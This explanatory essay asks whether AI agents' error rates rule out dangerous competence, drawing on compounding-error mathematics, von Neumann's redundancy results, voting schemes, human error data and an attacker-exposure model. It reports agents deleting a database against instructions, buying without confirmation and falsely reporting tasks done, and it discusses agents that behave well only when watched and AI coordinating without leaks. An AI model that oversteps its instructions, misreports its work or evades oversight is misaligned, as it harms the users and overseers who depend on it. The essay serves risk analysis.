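# Whether Human-Level Error Rates Are Compatible with Dangerous Competence

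## The question, the two sides and the terms

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions toward a goal, whereas a plain chatbot gives a single answer. An agent may browse websites, run code, send emails or change a database. Agents make a lot of mistakes. They charge customers the wrong amount, delete files they should have kept, and sometimes report a job as done when it isn't.

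Some people find AI systems' errors reassuring. They argue that a catastrophe would take a long chain of actions, which a system that makes mistakes booking a flight seems unlikely to complete. Others answer that people make such mistakes too, and that error-prone people have conquered empires, run large frauds and built weapons in secret. *Dangerous competence* here means the ability to complete a chain of actions that causes large-scale harm, whoever's goals the chain serves. The two sides disagree about how much reliability this takes and how much we can infer about AI systems from the human record.

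### The argument in premises

The sceptic about catastrophe reasons like this:

1. AI agents get some share of their steps wrong.
2. A catastrophe takes many steps.
3. Errors accumulate, so the chance of getting through falls as the steps mount up.
4. Therefore unreliable agents cannot bring a catastrophe about.

The reply turns the first two premises on people:

5. People also get some share of their steps wrong, and their harmful projects also take many steps.
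6. People complete such projects all the same.

If that is right, errors either don't accumulate in the way the sceptic supposes or do so too slowly to save anyone. The sceptic has a rejoinder:

7. People notice many of their own errors, other people correct more of them, and institutions keep backups for the rest.
8. AI agents have less of all this, so the human record tells us little about them.

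All these claims can be tested. How errors accumulate is partly a matter of arithmetic. Testing the rest requires counting how often people make errors and catch them, how many frauds and coups fail for each one that succeeds, and how far agents get before they break down. Two of the claims need particular care. The claim that an error-prone agent "cannot" succeed is much stronger than the claim that it "seldom does", and a sceptic who falls back on the weaker claim has to say how many attempts there will be. The successes cited against the sceptic may also be unrepresentative, because they are the ones that historians recorded.

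### What counts as an error

Suppose a pilot who means to climb to 11,000 feet sets the autopilot to 10,000. The co-pilot reads the figure back, notices the mistake and corrects it, and the flight lands on time. The wrong setting counts towards the crew's *slip rate*, the share of single actions that are wrong before any correction. It doesn't count towards their *uncorrected error rate*, the share of single actions that are wrong and never repaired. Nor is it a *fatal error*, which is a mistake that ends the project, either because nobody can undo it or because it gets the project stopped. A mistake that forces a crew to turn back is fatal in this sense, even if everyone survives. The flight is an example of *recovery* because it reached its goal despite an earlier mistake.

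The *hazard rate* is the chance, per unit of task length, that an attempt still under way fails at a given point. For example, the hazard rate for flights in their sixth hour is the share of those still on course after five hours that fail during the next hour.

*Exposure* means the discovery of a harmful project by someone able to stop it. Suppose the plane is carrying smuggled goods and flies at the wrong altitude. An air traffic controller notices the error on a screen and starts asking questions. For an honest crew, the controller's call is one more backup, but for smugglers it may end the operation.

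These measures can differ widely, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a crew makes 100,000 settings and gets 1,000 of them wrong, a slip rate of 1%. The pilots catch 990 of these mistakes and miss ten, so the uncorrected error rate is 0.01%. One of the ten forces a plane to turn back. An AI system that also gets 1% of its settings wrong has a human-level slip rate, but if it corrects only half its mistakes, 500 remain, fifty times the crew's number. Another system could make 3,000 mistakes, three times as many as the crew, but correct all but five, leaving half as many uncorrected as the crew did.

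So "human-level error rate" means little without a named measure. For fatal errors, it means one fatal error per 100,000 settings in this example. For hazard rate, it means failing no more often than a crew at the same stage of the flight, which a system might manage in the first hour but not in the sixth. For exposure, it means getting caught about as often as human smugglers do.

An agent's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Correlated errors* are mistakes that several people or systems make together, so they don't catch each other's. For example, if both pilots mishear the controller in the same way, one won't notice the mistake when the other reads the number back.

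### Who argues what

Yann LeCun, a New York University professor and Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, is the usual source for the claim that errors accumulate in language models that write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he argued that each token has some chance of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable ones, so the chance of staying within that set shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. This holds if the errors are independent of one another, which he called "a very strong assumption". He was still presenting the formula with the same caveat at a seminar in September 2025, where he said that only a major redesign could fix the problem, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

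His formula gives the chance that an answer of a certain length is correct. Concluding that attempts to cause a catastrophe would fail takes a separate argument, because the formula treats every error as fatal. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but doubts that it applies, since a system that works with a checker (a program that rejects invalid steps) can go back and try again. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* observed that even without a checker, a model can reach a wrong answer midway through its reasoning, revise it and finish with the right one.

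Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that poor reliability limits AI, chiefly its deployment. For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), they and others tested 15 models, from early 2024 to mid-2026, on general web and file work and on simulated customer service, repeating each task five times. They found that reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose much faster. Their reliability score combines how consistent an agent is from run to run, how well it copes with disturbances, and how well its stated confidence matches its results. In *New Paper*, an essay on an earlier draft of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan put the accuracy needed for unsupervised, high-stakes work at 99.9% to 99.999%, and doubted that agents built on language models were on track to reach it.

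That is a claim about when to trust an agent with a job. It doesn't follow that an untrustworthy agent is harmless, and the study warns that an agent can score well on reliability and still pursue the wrong goals. Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to the sceptic's conclusion elsewhere, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they discuss agents trained by trial and error to maximise a single objective over a long period. They expect such agents to be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in the open-ended real world. This judgement is about one way of building agents, which they regard as notorious for going wrong.

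On the other side, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, argues in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) that small forces have occasionally conquered large parts of the world with only modest advantages in technology and cunning. His argument does not involve error rates, so people who cite the conquistadors to show that humans succeed despite their blunders are using his examples for an argument he did not make. He also wrote that this history proves nothing about AI, "even if it is suggestive".

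The fourth position disputes a premise of the debate, that people err constantly. *Humans are very reliable agents*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, was written to explain why self-driving cars were so late. Its author made rough estimates from road deaths, plane crashes and similar events, and concluded that people avoid disaster many orders of magnitude more reliably than the machine-learning models of the time did their own tasks. The author also feared that engineering for reliability would produce AI that is almost always safe but fails terribly in conditions nobody foresaw.

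The post and the people it contradicts are mostly discussing different kinds of error. As one commenter pointed out, a driver makes many decisions that the next decision can correct, and only a few that are a matter of life and death. The post estimates something close to a fatal error rate, while people who say that humans err all the time are talking about slips. The same driver can slip often but very rarely make a fatal error.

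Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo and several others found more agreement than they expected about how long AI agents will stay unreliable. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, none of them would be much surprised if AI systems still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. Kokotajlo's side thought that such flaws would probably be gone within ten years, and plausibly within five, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected it to take much longer. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, also expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, which it says would make today's limits moot. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is therefore about timing, and their forecasts don't settle what an unreliable agent could do in the meantime.

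### Three routes to harm

An AI might pursue a long harmful project by itself. The sceptic has this route in mind, and it is the most demanding one for the agent, which must keep its hazard rate low over the whole chain and also avoid exposure. Narayanan and Kapoor add a hurdle before the chain begins, which is that a system has to prove itself in less critical work long before anyone gives it power over consequential decisions. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, its owners shut it down and redesign it. In the terms above, that robot has made a fatal error through exposure. The hurdle is lower for an agent that behaves well while people are watching. Narayanan and Kapoor take that possibility seriously but regard it as an engineering problem.

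A second possibility is that people use the AI for harm and correct its mistakes as they go, so the agent never has to complete the chain alone. Rabanser and colleagues note that coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because a person reviews the output before it takes effect, and that an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks can be a useful assistant but an unacceptable replacement. That reasoning applies whatever the person's intentions. A fraudster, for example, can discard the bad emails and send the good ones. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a phishing attack, a model might scan profiles, pick targets and write messages, while the attacker's code contains the plan that turns these harmless-looking tasks into a crime. The danger depends on how reliable the attacker and the tool are together, and the AI's error rate alone may be a very poor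 guide to that.

The sceptic's argument gives no protection against accidents, because the error itself does the damage and more mistakes mean more harm. Rabanser and colleagues cite three real cases: Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions forbidding it, OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. All three were small. An accident can be catastrophic only if a great deal depends on the system that fails. Narayanan and Kapoor describe one such case, in which an agent controls almost every consumer device and wipes out data everywhere, but they see that concentration of power as a bigger problem than the accident. *AI demands unprecedented reliability*, another LessWrong post, also starts from this dependence. It calls for greater reliability than any past technology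 has achieved, since a solution can fail suddenly after a society has come to rely on it, as the potato did in Ireland.

### Where people and agents may differ

The rejoinder about noticing and backups bundles together several differences, and they don't all favour the sceptic.

People may be better than AI agents at knowing when they are wrong. In the earlier draft by Rabanser and colleagues, most models' confidence distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones no better than chance on one of the two sets of tasks. In the later version, with newer models, overall confidence matched overall success more closely, but confidence had become a better guide to which answers were wrong only in customer service tasks, not in general work. The same models coped well when the researchers deliberately made their tools fail. Agents seem to handle failures that come with an error message better than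 their own silent mistakes, though two sets of tasks are limited evidence.

Caution also helps people. A commenter on *Humans are very reliable agents* noted that a driver who sees something odd ahead slows down, and so doesn't need to identify it correctly. *Common Ground* argues that an AI system can do well on average and still behave far worse than any human would in the rare worst case.

People are reliable partly because of the safeguards around them. Commenters on the same post credited road engineers, surgical procedures that took many years to improve, and jobs that developed around the kinds of mistakes people make. Agents make different mistakes, so safeguards designed for people may miss them. Whether agents can have safeguards of their own is a separate question. A second AI can check the first one's work, but if it is a copy of the first, the two may make the same errors.

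The last difference, by contrast, would favor AI. A commenter on *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* argued that employees have conflicting interests and can refuse to go along with something objectionable, and that large conspiracies tend to leak, whereas AI would have no such trouble coordinating with itself. If so, a group of AI agents would be less likely than a group of human plotters to be exposed from within.

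It also weakens the reply on the human side. An airline crew can rely on controllers, mechanics and inspectors to catch its mistakes. Smugglers have to hide from most of these people, so they lose much of the correction that makes flying safe, and a harmful project is more like smuggling than like flying an airliner. A state that builds weapons in secret falls somewhere in between, because its own laboratories and inspectors can check the work without exposing it.

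## What the mathematics says about errors in long projects

LeCun's argument that errors accumulate takes one line of algebra. Suppose that every step of a task goes wrong with probability e, that no step affects the next, and that nobody ever repairs a mistake. One step succeeds with probability 1 − e, two in a row succeed with probability (1 − e) × (1 − e), and a task of n steps succeeds with probability

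(1 − e)^n.

With e at 1%, a ten-step task succeeds about 90% of the time, a 100-step task about 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step task roughly once in 23,000 attempts. Miranda's rule of thumb for the length at which success drops to half is 0.69 divided by e. That comes to about 70 steps at an error rate of 1% and 700 at 0.1%, so an agent that errs a tenth as often can manage tasks ten times as long, but any error rate above zero still makes a long enough task likely to fail.

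The result depends on what counts as a step. LeCun's steps are tokens, but a project consists of actions, and an agent may write hundreds of tokens per action. An agent that got 1% of its tokens irreparably wrong would struggle to finish a paragraph, so error rates per token and per action are not interchangeable. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measures a task's length by the fewest actions a perfect agent would need. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight. An agent that spends 50 actions failing to buy them has still failed at a short task. The steps of a catastrophe are also actions, and e is the share of them that go irreparably wrong.

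In a debate that The Decoder reported, LeCun argued that language models currently pose no existential threat because they cannot truly plan. He does not base his view of the danger on this formula.

### Repair

Now let someone catch a share c of the errors in time to undo them. Only the remainder, e(1 − c), counts against the project. This is the uncorrected error rate, and the chance of success becomes

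(1 − e(1 − c))^n.

Most of the benefit of catching errors comes from the last few percentage points of the catch rate. With 1,000 steps and a 1% slip rate, as before, catching half the errors raises the chance of success from 0.004% to only 0.7%. Catching 90% raises it to 37%, catching 95% to about 61%, and catching 99% to 90%.

With this kind of repair, LeCun's curve still falls exponentially, but more slowly. Catching 95% of errors gives a 20,000-step project the same low chance of success as a 1,000-step project with no repair.

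If errors can be corrected later, the chance of success need not keep falling as a project gets longer. Miranda proposes, as a hypothesis to test against real runs, a model in which a system is either on track or off track and can return to the track at any later step. If it leaves the track with probability 1% per step and returns with probability 20%, it spends about 95% of its time on track in the long run. Its chance of being on track at the end is then about the same after 1,000 steps as after a million. The model can't hold for every mistake, because some can't be undone. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that is moving a database and deletes the backup before the transfer has finished. If the transfer then fails, the agent has no way to recover.

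So only the fatal errors compound. If one error in 100 is fatal and the agent eventually repairs all the others, an error rate of 1% per step gives about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. Counting every error in LeCun's formula may therefore underestimate the chance of success by a factor of thousands.

### Repeated attempts

A failed project can sometimes be tried again. If each of ten independent tries has a 30% chance of success, the probability that all ten fail is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so the probability that at least one succeeds is about 97%.

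The 97% figure assumes that the tries are independent. Suppose the 30% success rate arises because three targets in ten are wide open and the other seven are secure. Ten tries against ten targets chosen at random still have a 97% chance of at least one success, but ten tries against a single target have a 30% chance, the same as one try, because whatever stopped the first try will also stop the rest.

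Repeated attempts help little when an agent has almost no chance of succeeding on each one. At roughly 0.004% per attempt, it takes about 16,000 attempts to reach a 50% chance of at least one success. Repetition matters much more once the chance per attempt reaches a few percent, and the attempts can come from different sources. If 100 independent groups each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

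### Exposure

Failed attempts can also get the attacker caught. Let each try succeed with probability p, and let each failure lead to exposure with probability d, after which there are no more tries. Write S for the chance of succeeding eventually. The first try succeeds with probability p. With probability (1 − p)(1 − d) it fails quietly, and the attacker is back at the start with the same prospects as before. Therefore

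S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S,

which rearranges to

S = p / (p + (1 − p)d).

With p at 5%, an attacker whose failures lead to exposure 2% of the time eventually succeeds in about 72% of cases. If half of all failures lead to exposure, an equally skilled attacker succeeds in about 10% of cases. The chance of eventual success is even when d is about equal to p, so an attacker who seldom succeeds on any one attempt will still probably succeed eventually if a failure is even less likely to lead to exposure.

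This formula overstates the attacker's chances in one respect, because it assumes unlimited tries. With p at 5% and d at 2%, an attacker who has the time or money for only ten tries succeeds in about 37% of cases.

Exposure also makes correcting errors less useful, because a correction may itself attract attention. For example, a computer may record both a wrong password and the right one typed after it. The agent described earlier makes errors on 1% of steps and catches 95% of them, which gives it a 61% chance of finishing 1,000 steps. If 5% of the errors it corrects still raise an alarm that ends the project, its chance falls to about 38%.

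### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Repair depends on somebody noticing the error, and whoever checks can be wrong too. The mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could work reliably if every part sometimes failed, including the parts that corrected the others. He posed the question in his 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956.

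He began with a memory cell that stores a single yes or no and has some small probability of accidentally flipping it in each cycle. At 1% per cycle, the cell still holds the right answer about 57% of the time after 100 cycles. After 1,000 cycles, it is no better than a coin toss. This resembles LeCun's argument, except that a second flip can undo the first, so the chance of being right falls to a half instead of zero.

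Von Neumann's first remedy was to run three copies of a machine and pass on whatever answer at least two of them gave. Say that each copy is wrong with probability h, independently of the others. At least two are wrong with probability 3h² − 2h³, which is smaller than h as long as h is below a half. But the part that takes the majority also malfunctions, with probability ε, so the answer that comes out is wrong with probability

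ε + (1 − 2ε)(3h² − 2h³).

If the machine repeats this at stage after stage and ε is below one sixth, the error rate settles slightly above ε. If parts fail 8% of the time, for example, the error rate settles at around 10%, however many stages follow. If ε is one sixth or more, the error rate climbs towards 50% and the output becomes meaningless.

With the most favourable wiring, parts must fail less than one sixth of the time for errors to stay under control. For a design that could carry out any computation, von Neumann could prove that errors stayed under control only if parts failed less than 0.73% of the time. That design was wildly impractical, because each further stage tripled the number of parts. A calculation 160 stages deep would have needed more parts than physicists thought there were electrons in the universe.

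Von Neumann then found a design for long calculations that needs far fewer parts. It carries each signal on a bundle of lines instead of one, and counts the bundle as a yes if at least 93% of the lines fire and as a no if at most 7% do. After each operation, extra parts bring the lines in a bundle back towards agreement. The design works only if its parts fail less than about 1.07% of the time. With parts that fail 0.5% of the time, an operation malfunctions about 3% of the time on bundles of 1,000 lines, but less than once in a billion on bundles of 10,000. He calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need 14,000 copies of everything in it to run for eight hours between errors. He judged this impractical for the technology of his day, though not unreasonable for a brain.

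The thresholds apply to his circuits, not to AI agents. But the general result contradicts the claim that unreliable parts can never complete a long chain of steps. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025) restates the result in modern terms: a circuit of noisy parts can imitate any perfect circuit with reasonable accuracy if each part's error rate stays below a critical level, though it needs more stages.

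Von Neumann also pointed out that if a machine's output comes from one final part, the whole machine can be no more reliable than that part. Bundling removes this limit only by never reducing the signal to a single line. Many projects have a similar limit. If one person has to carry out the decisive act and gets a single chance, the project can be no more reliable than that person, even if a hundred advisers have checked the plan.

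### Voting, one step at a time

Von Neumann's copies are easy to make with a language model, since anyone can put the same question to it many times. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves that voting among the answers at each step can keep a long chain reliable even if errors are never repaired. If the samples at each step are independent, and the right answer is more likely than any wrong one by a fixed margin, the number of votes needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the chain's length. A chain 1,000 times longer therefore needs only some extra votes at each step, whereas under LeCun's formula it would need an error rate 1,000 times lower.

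*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take just over a million moves. Leading models working alone do well up to five or six disks and then fail almost completely. Meyerson and colleagues instead used a separate language model call for each move, and kept sampling answers until one led every other by a set number of votes. Their system made more than a million moves without an error, using relatively small models.

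By their formula, if a model gets a single move right 99% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes gives a 20-disk run about a 34% chance of having no errors. Requiring a lead of four votes raises that to about 99%.

The puzzle suited this method because the researchers defined the steps in advance and made each small enough for the right move to be the most likely answer. They left open how a system might find such a division itself. A project that other people are resisting does not come as a list of a million small moves, each with a known right answer. Voting also has to happen before an action. Ten copies of a model can vote on the wording of an email, but another vote cannot change it once it is sent. However, a person with a detailed plan could supply some of the missing structure, so the result is more worrying for AI that people use as a tool than for AI that acts alone.

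### Mistakes in common

All these gains shrink when the voters make the same mistakes. If three checkers are each wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.7% of the time. If three of those five percentage points instead come from a mistake that all three share, such as one caused by a misleading manual, the majority is wrong about 3.1% of the time. Adding a hundred more checkers who have read the same manual can't bring the figure below 3%.

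The difference grows over a long project. Over 100 decisions in a row, a single checker gets everything right 0.6% of the time, compared with 48% for three independent checkers and 4% for three checkers with the shared mistake.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) expresses the loss by dividing the improvement from voting by the improvement that voting would bring if failures were independent. The checkers with the misleading manual get about 44% of the gain that independent failures would allow. How much real models' errors overlap has to be measured, but *Cognitive Cells* (2026) treats copies of one unchanging model as the extreme case of a correlated group.

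That seems hard to reconcile with the Towers of Hanoi result, in which copies of a model corrected one another a million times. The kind of error probably explains the difference. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes slips that vary from one sample to the next from gaps in knowledge that affect every sample alike. Voting removes only the slips. Meyerson and colleagues also discarded any answer that showed signs of trouble, such as the wrong format, because they expected such answers to share errors. Arbuzov and colleagues admit that they can't tell in advance which kind of error a task will produce, and therefore whether voting will help.

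Voting can even make a system less reliable than its best agent. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) models a three-agent system that fails mainly when the two weaker agents are wrong together and outvote the strongest. For example, if one agent is wrong 1% of the time and the other two are each wrong 20% of the time, all independently, the majority is wrong 4.3% of the time, more often than the best agent alone.

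Another option is to give one agent more time. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) compares this with voting in a stylised model. In its worked example, an agent is wrong 16% of the time, and further thinking can't reduce that below 8%. A large vote beats long thinking only if less than about half of the agent's errors are ones all the voters would make.

### Four kinds of harmful project

How reliable an attacker has to be depends on whether failures end the project and whether anyone notices them. Phishing, which uses fake messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money, can be repeated, and failed attempts attract little attention because most people delete the message. Armed robbery can also be repeated, but it is conspicuous. A coup usually allows only one attempt, which can't be undone. A secret weapons programme has to stay hidden for years.

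The formulas above give the requirements for an even chance of success, assuming that each attempt takes 1,000 steps, 0.1% of failures lead to exposure in the first case and 50% in the second, and the secret programme must last five years.

| Structure | Success needed per attempt | Highest uncorrected error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable and hard to notice | 0.1% | 0.69% |
| Repeatable but conspicuous | 33% | 0.11% |
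| One irreversible attempt | 50% | 0.07% |
| Long concealment | 71%, with a 71% chance of staying hidden | 0.035%, with a weekly risk of exposure of 0.13% |

The exposure rates are invented, but the pattern does not depend much on them. An attacker whose failures usually go unnoticed needs a success rate 500 times lower than one who gets a single chance. Yet the error rate per step can be only ten times higher, because over 1,000 steps even a small increase in that rate greatly reduces the chance of success. An agent with an uncorrected error rate of 1% does not meet even the least demanding requirement in the table. The sceptic's case is therefore strong for long chains of steps in which few errors are repaired, including those that an attacker can repeat.

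The number of steps matters more than anything else in the table. Suppose the quiet, repeatable attempt takes ten steps instead of 1,000. The attacker still needs to succeed only once in 1,000 tries, and an agent that gets half its steps irreparably wrong would manage that. It would need about 500 tries on average before it either succeeded or got caught, which is far more manageable for software than for a person. Unreliability therefore offers almost no protection against short attacks that nobody notices when they fail.

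Small weekly chances add up over a long project, which helps an attacker who needs only one success and hurts a plotter who must never be exposed. Over five years, an attacker with a 1% chance of success each week has about a 93% chance of succeeding at least once, while a plotter with a 1% chance of exposure each week has about a 7% chance of keeping the secret. Adding people has a similar effect, because each extra attacker adds a chance of success and each extra person who knows the secret adds a chance of exposure.

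Real projects often combine these structures. Coup plotters need a period of concealment before their single attempt, and both have to go well. A thief who breaks into a computer network may get in by trying many times and then have to stay unnoticed for months. In such cases an agent has to be good enough for the hardest stage, and one that can manage the first stage may be far from good enough for the next.

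### Where the assumptions fail

Every formula so far uses a constant error rate. Von Neumann called this assumption unrealistic for his own machines, where a part's chance of failing might depend on its inputs, history or surroundings. It is at least as unrealistic for agents. LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that training can prepare a model for perhaps 80% of what people will ask, but that the rest is a very long tail of unfamiliar requests. A project that nobody has carried out before would presumably have a disproportionate number of unfamiliar steps.

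Arbuzov and colleagues build their reply to LeCun on differences between steps. They argue that only a small share of tokens, around 9% in one study they cite, really depends on distant context, and that the rest become easier as a text goes on. If k of the n steps are critical and go wrong with probability a, while the others go wrong with a much smaller probability b, success has the probability

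(1 − a)^k × (1 − b)^(n − k).

Uneven error rates alone don't make a long project more likely to succeed. If a project has 1,000 steps, of which 20 are critical with a 5% error rate and the rest have a 0.01% error rate, its chance of success is about 33%, the same as LeCun's formula gives for the average error rate. If the project doubles in length and all the extra steps are routine, the chance falls only to 29%, whereas LeCun's formula gives 11%. So the reply works only if critical decisions increase more slowly than the total number of steps. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that they do, and acknowledge that their model combines other people's findings and that nobody has yet fitted it to a single set of data. Their assumption seems reasonable for writing a book, but it is more doubtful for a project with opponents, who can keep presenting the agent with new critical decisions.

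Agents can also get worse as a task goes on. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5 and Claude 4 models more than 3,100 times on tasks of increasing length, and found that planning mistakes and forgotten constraints made up a growing share of the failures. The length that agents could manage varied with the kind of task. An agent controlling a robot might handle single moves well but fail completely at three in a row, a length that agents working on websites handled easily. An error rate from a short task, or from a different kind of task, is therefore a poor predictor of the error rate on a long one.

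Errors also do not arrive independently. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It reports that runs tend either to go well or to derail badly, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict which. Much of the evidence for this pattern comes from Vending-Bench, a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. The capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop of confused behaviour and rarely got out. One simulated business is thin evidence for a general rule, but the survey also cites work on coding agents in which warning signs appeared before the failure, which would not happen if each error were unrelated to what came before.

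Chen and colleagues stress that this is no more reassuring than LeCun's account. Harmful projects may well be more likely to succeed, because clustering the same number of errors in fewer runs leaves more runs without errors. Suppose that half of all runs have an uncorrected error rate of 0.1% per step and the other half 1.9%, for an average of 1%. LeCun's formula, applied to the average, gives a 1,000-step project a 0.004% chance of success. The actual chance is about 18%, nearly all of it from the runs with the lower error rate.

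How much an attacker gains by retrying at that 18% success rate depends on why some runs succeed and others fail. If the difference is luck at the start of each run, at least one of ten tries succeeds about 87% of the time. If the difference is something that stays the same between tries, such as a false belief about how the target works, that figure falls to about 49%, and more tries hardly help. An agent with a false belief keeps failing in the same way, and each failure gives someone another chance to notice.

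## How often people err and how often they catch it

An agent that makes an irreparable mistake on 1% of its steps has almost no chance of finishing a 1,000-step project. People err more often than that in ordinary mental work and still finish long projects, so their success must depend heavily on what happens after they make a mistake.

### Errors in code and spreadsheets

Raymond Panko, who studies spreadsheets at the University of Hawaii, has collected error counts from many kinds of work. His paper *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) reports that people usually make one to five errors per 100 actions on simple tasks that take some thought, such as doing a calculation or writing a line of code.

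The largest counts come from code inspection, in which a programmer's colleagues read part of a program line by line and list every error they find. Panko lists four sets of industrial data covering around 10,000 inspections in total. The number of errors divided by the number of lines was 1.9% in a set of more than 6,000 inspections, 2.0% in a national study of software quality, 3.2% in 2,500 inspections at Cisco and 3.7% at AT&T. Error rates in spreadsheets are similar. In 14 laboratory studies, 967 people working alone got an average of 3.9% of their cells wrong.

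These figures understate how often people slip, because programmers fix some errors before anyone else sees the code and inspectors miss some of the rest. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) likewise describes the 2% to 5% of spreadsheet formulas that are wrong as uncorrected errors. If inspectors find 60% to 80% of the errors that reach them, which is Panko's range for teams, the industrial rates imply true error rates at inspection of about 2.4% to 6.2%. The slip rate must be higher still, because it includes the errors that programmers had already fixed.

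Error rates also depend on the size of the action. *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) estimates that people make errors in 0.2% to 0.5% of mechanical actions, such as typing a word, and in 2% to 5% of larger units, such as a sentence or a formula. Documents of any substantial length nearly always contain an error. So there is no single human error rate to compare with an AI agent's. One action by an agent might correspond to a typed word or to a page of code, and the human rate is already ten times as high for a sentence as for a word.

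Error rates also depend on conditions. Panko reproduces multipliers, based partly on expert judgement, from a 1983 handbook by Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann. For work that requires diagnosis and decisions, moderately high stress multiplies the normal error rate by five for experienced workers and by ten for people with less than six months in the job. A normal rate of 2% would become 10% or 20%. Very low stress doubles the rate, presumably because people stop paying attention. After about the first six months, more experience hardly lowers the rate. Most people who attempt a coup are under stress and have never done it before, so the range of 1% to 5% probably understates their error rate.

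### Which mistakes people notice

Panko describes a 1984 study by the psychologist Carl Martin Allwood of people solving statistics problems. They corrected many of their errors as they worked but missed many others. Sometimes they checked because a result looked odd or because they suspected a particular mistake. Often they checked their recent work without suspecting anything, and these routine checks also turned up errors.

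How many get past depends on the kind of error. Panko gives these figures for spreadsheets, and calls the detection rates rough:

| Kind of error | Share of actions | Share that people find |
|---|---|---|
| Typing or pointing to the wrong cell | 0.2% to 0.5% | 85% to 99% |
| Wrong formula | 2% to 5% | 40% to 60% |
| Wrong overall model, such as a forgotten cost | No figure | Close to 0% |

People find typing errors easily because the word on the screen differs from the word they meant to type. If they meant the wrong thing, checking doesn't help much. Someone who has left the cost of insurance out of a budget can add up the column three times and get the same total each time. People therefore usually notice their typing errors, but they notice only some of their errors in reasoning and few of the errors in their plans, such as a plot's dependence on a general who was never going to join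 it.

People don't realise how many of their own errors they miss. Panko mentions a study of how often drivers press the wrong pedal. Its director worried that this would happen too rarely to measure, but it happened about once an hour. Panko's explanation is that people remember the errors they fix and have no way of counting the others.

Having other people inspect code catches many of its errors, and teams catch far more than individuals, but both still miss many. According to Panko's 2008 paper, a lone inspector finds 40% to 60% of the errors and a team finds 70% to 80%. His 2016 paper gives 20% to 40% for individuals and 60% to 80% for teams. The two ranges for individuals are hard to reconcile, and may come from studies whose errors were easier or harder to find.

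In an experiment by Panko, individuals found 63% of the errors in a spreadsheet and teams of three found 83%. If the three had missed errors independently, the team would have found 95%. In a software experiment he cites, individuals found 23% and teams of three found 44%, while three independent checkers would have found 54%. In both experiments, the teams achieved roughly two thirds of the gain expected from independent checkers.

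Some errors are probably hard for everyone to find. In another spreadsheet study, experienced developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than one developer in ten found the three hardest ones, and no developer found all 14. Adding similar people to the team would do little to catch errors like these.

### In the cockpit

Airlines have better data on what happens after someone makes an error. In a Line Operations Safety Audit, a trained observer, usually a pilot, sits behind the crew on an ordinary scheduled flight and records each error, who noticed it and what followed. According to Klinect, Murray and colleagues in *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)*, crews can refuse to be observed, observers write down no names, and the airline signs an agreement not to discipline anyone over the findings. Crews may still take more care when someone is watching, so the counts are more likely to be too low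 than too high.

*Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006) pools 4,532 of these flights from 25 audits between 2002 and 2006. Observers saw at least one error on about 80% of flights and recorded 13,675 errors, or about three per flight. Crews either didn't notice or didn't respond to about 45% of them. About 25% of errors had consequences, with 6% leading to another error and 19% putting the aircraft into a state that clearly reduced its margin of safety, such as flying too fast or heading for the wrong runway. A third of all flights were in such a state at some point.

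Three quarters of the errors had no consequences, but not always because the crews caught them. Crews missed or ignored 45% of all errors, and only 25% had consequences, so at least 20% got no response and were still harmless. Many of these were presumably small, since the audits count any departure from what the crew or the airline intended, including a skipped announcement or a checklist recited from memory.

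Errors in handling the aircraft made up a third of all errors but three quarters of those with consequences. More than half of handling errors had consequences, compared with about one in eight procedural errors.

People also sometimes fail to correct errors they have noticed. On 5% of flights, the crew approached the runway outside the airline's limits for a stable approach, for example too fast or too high. The standard remedy is to climb away and try again, but only 5% of those crews did so. The rest landed, although they knew they were outside the limits.

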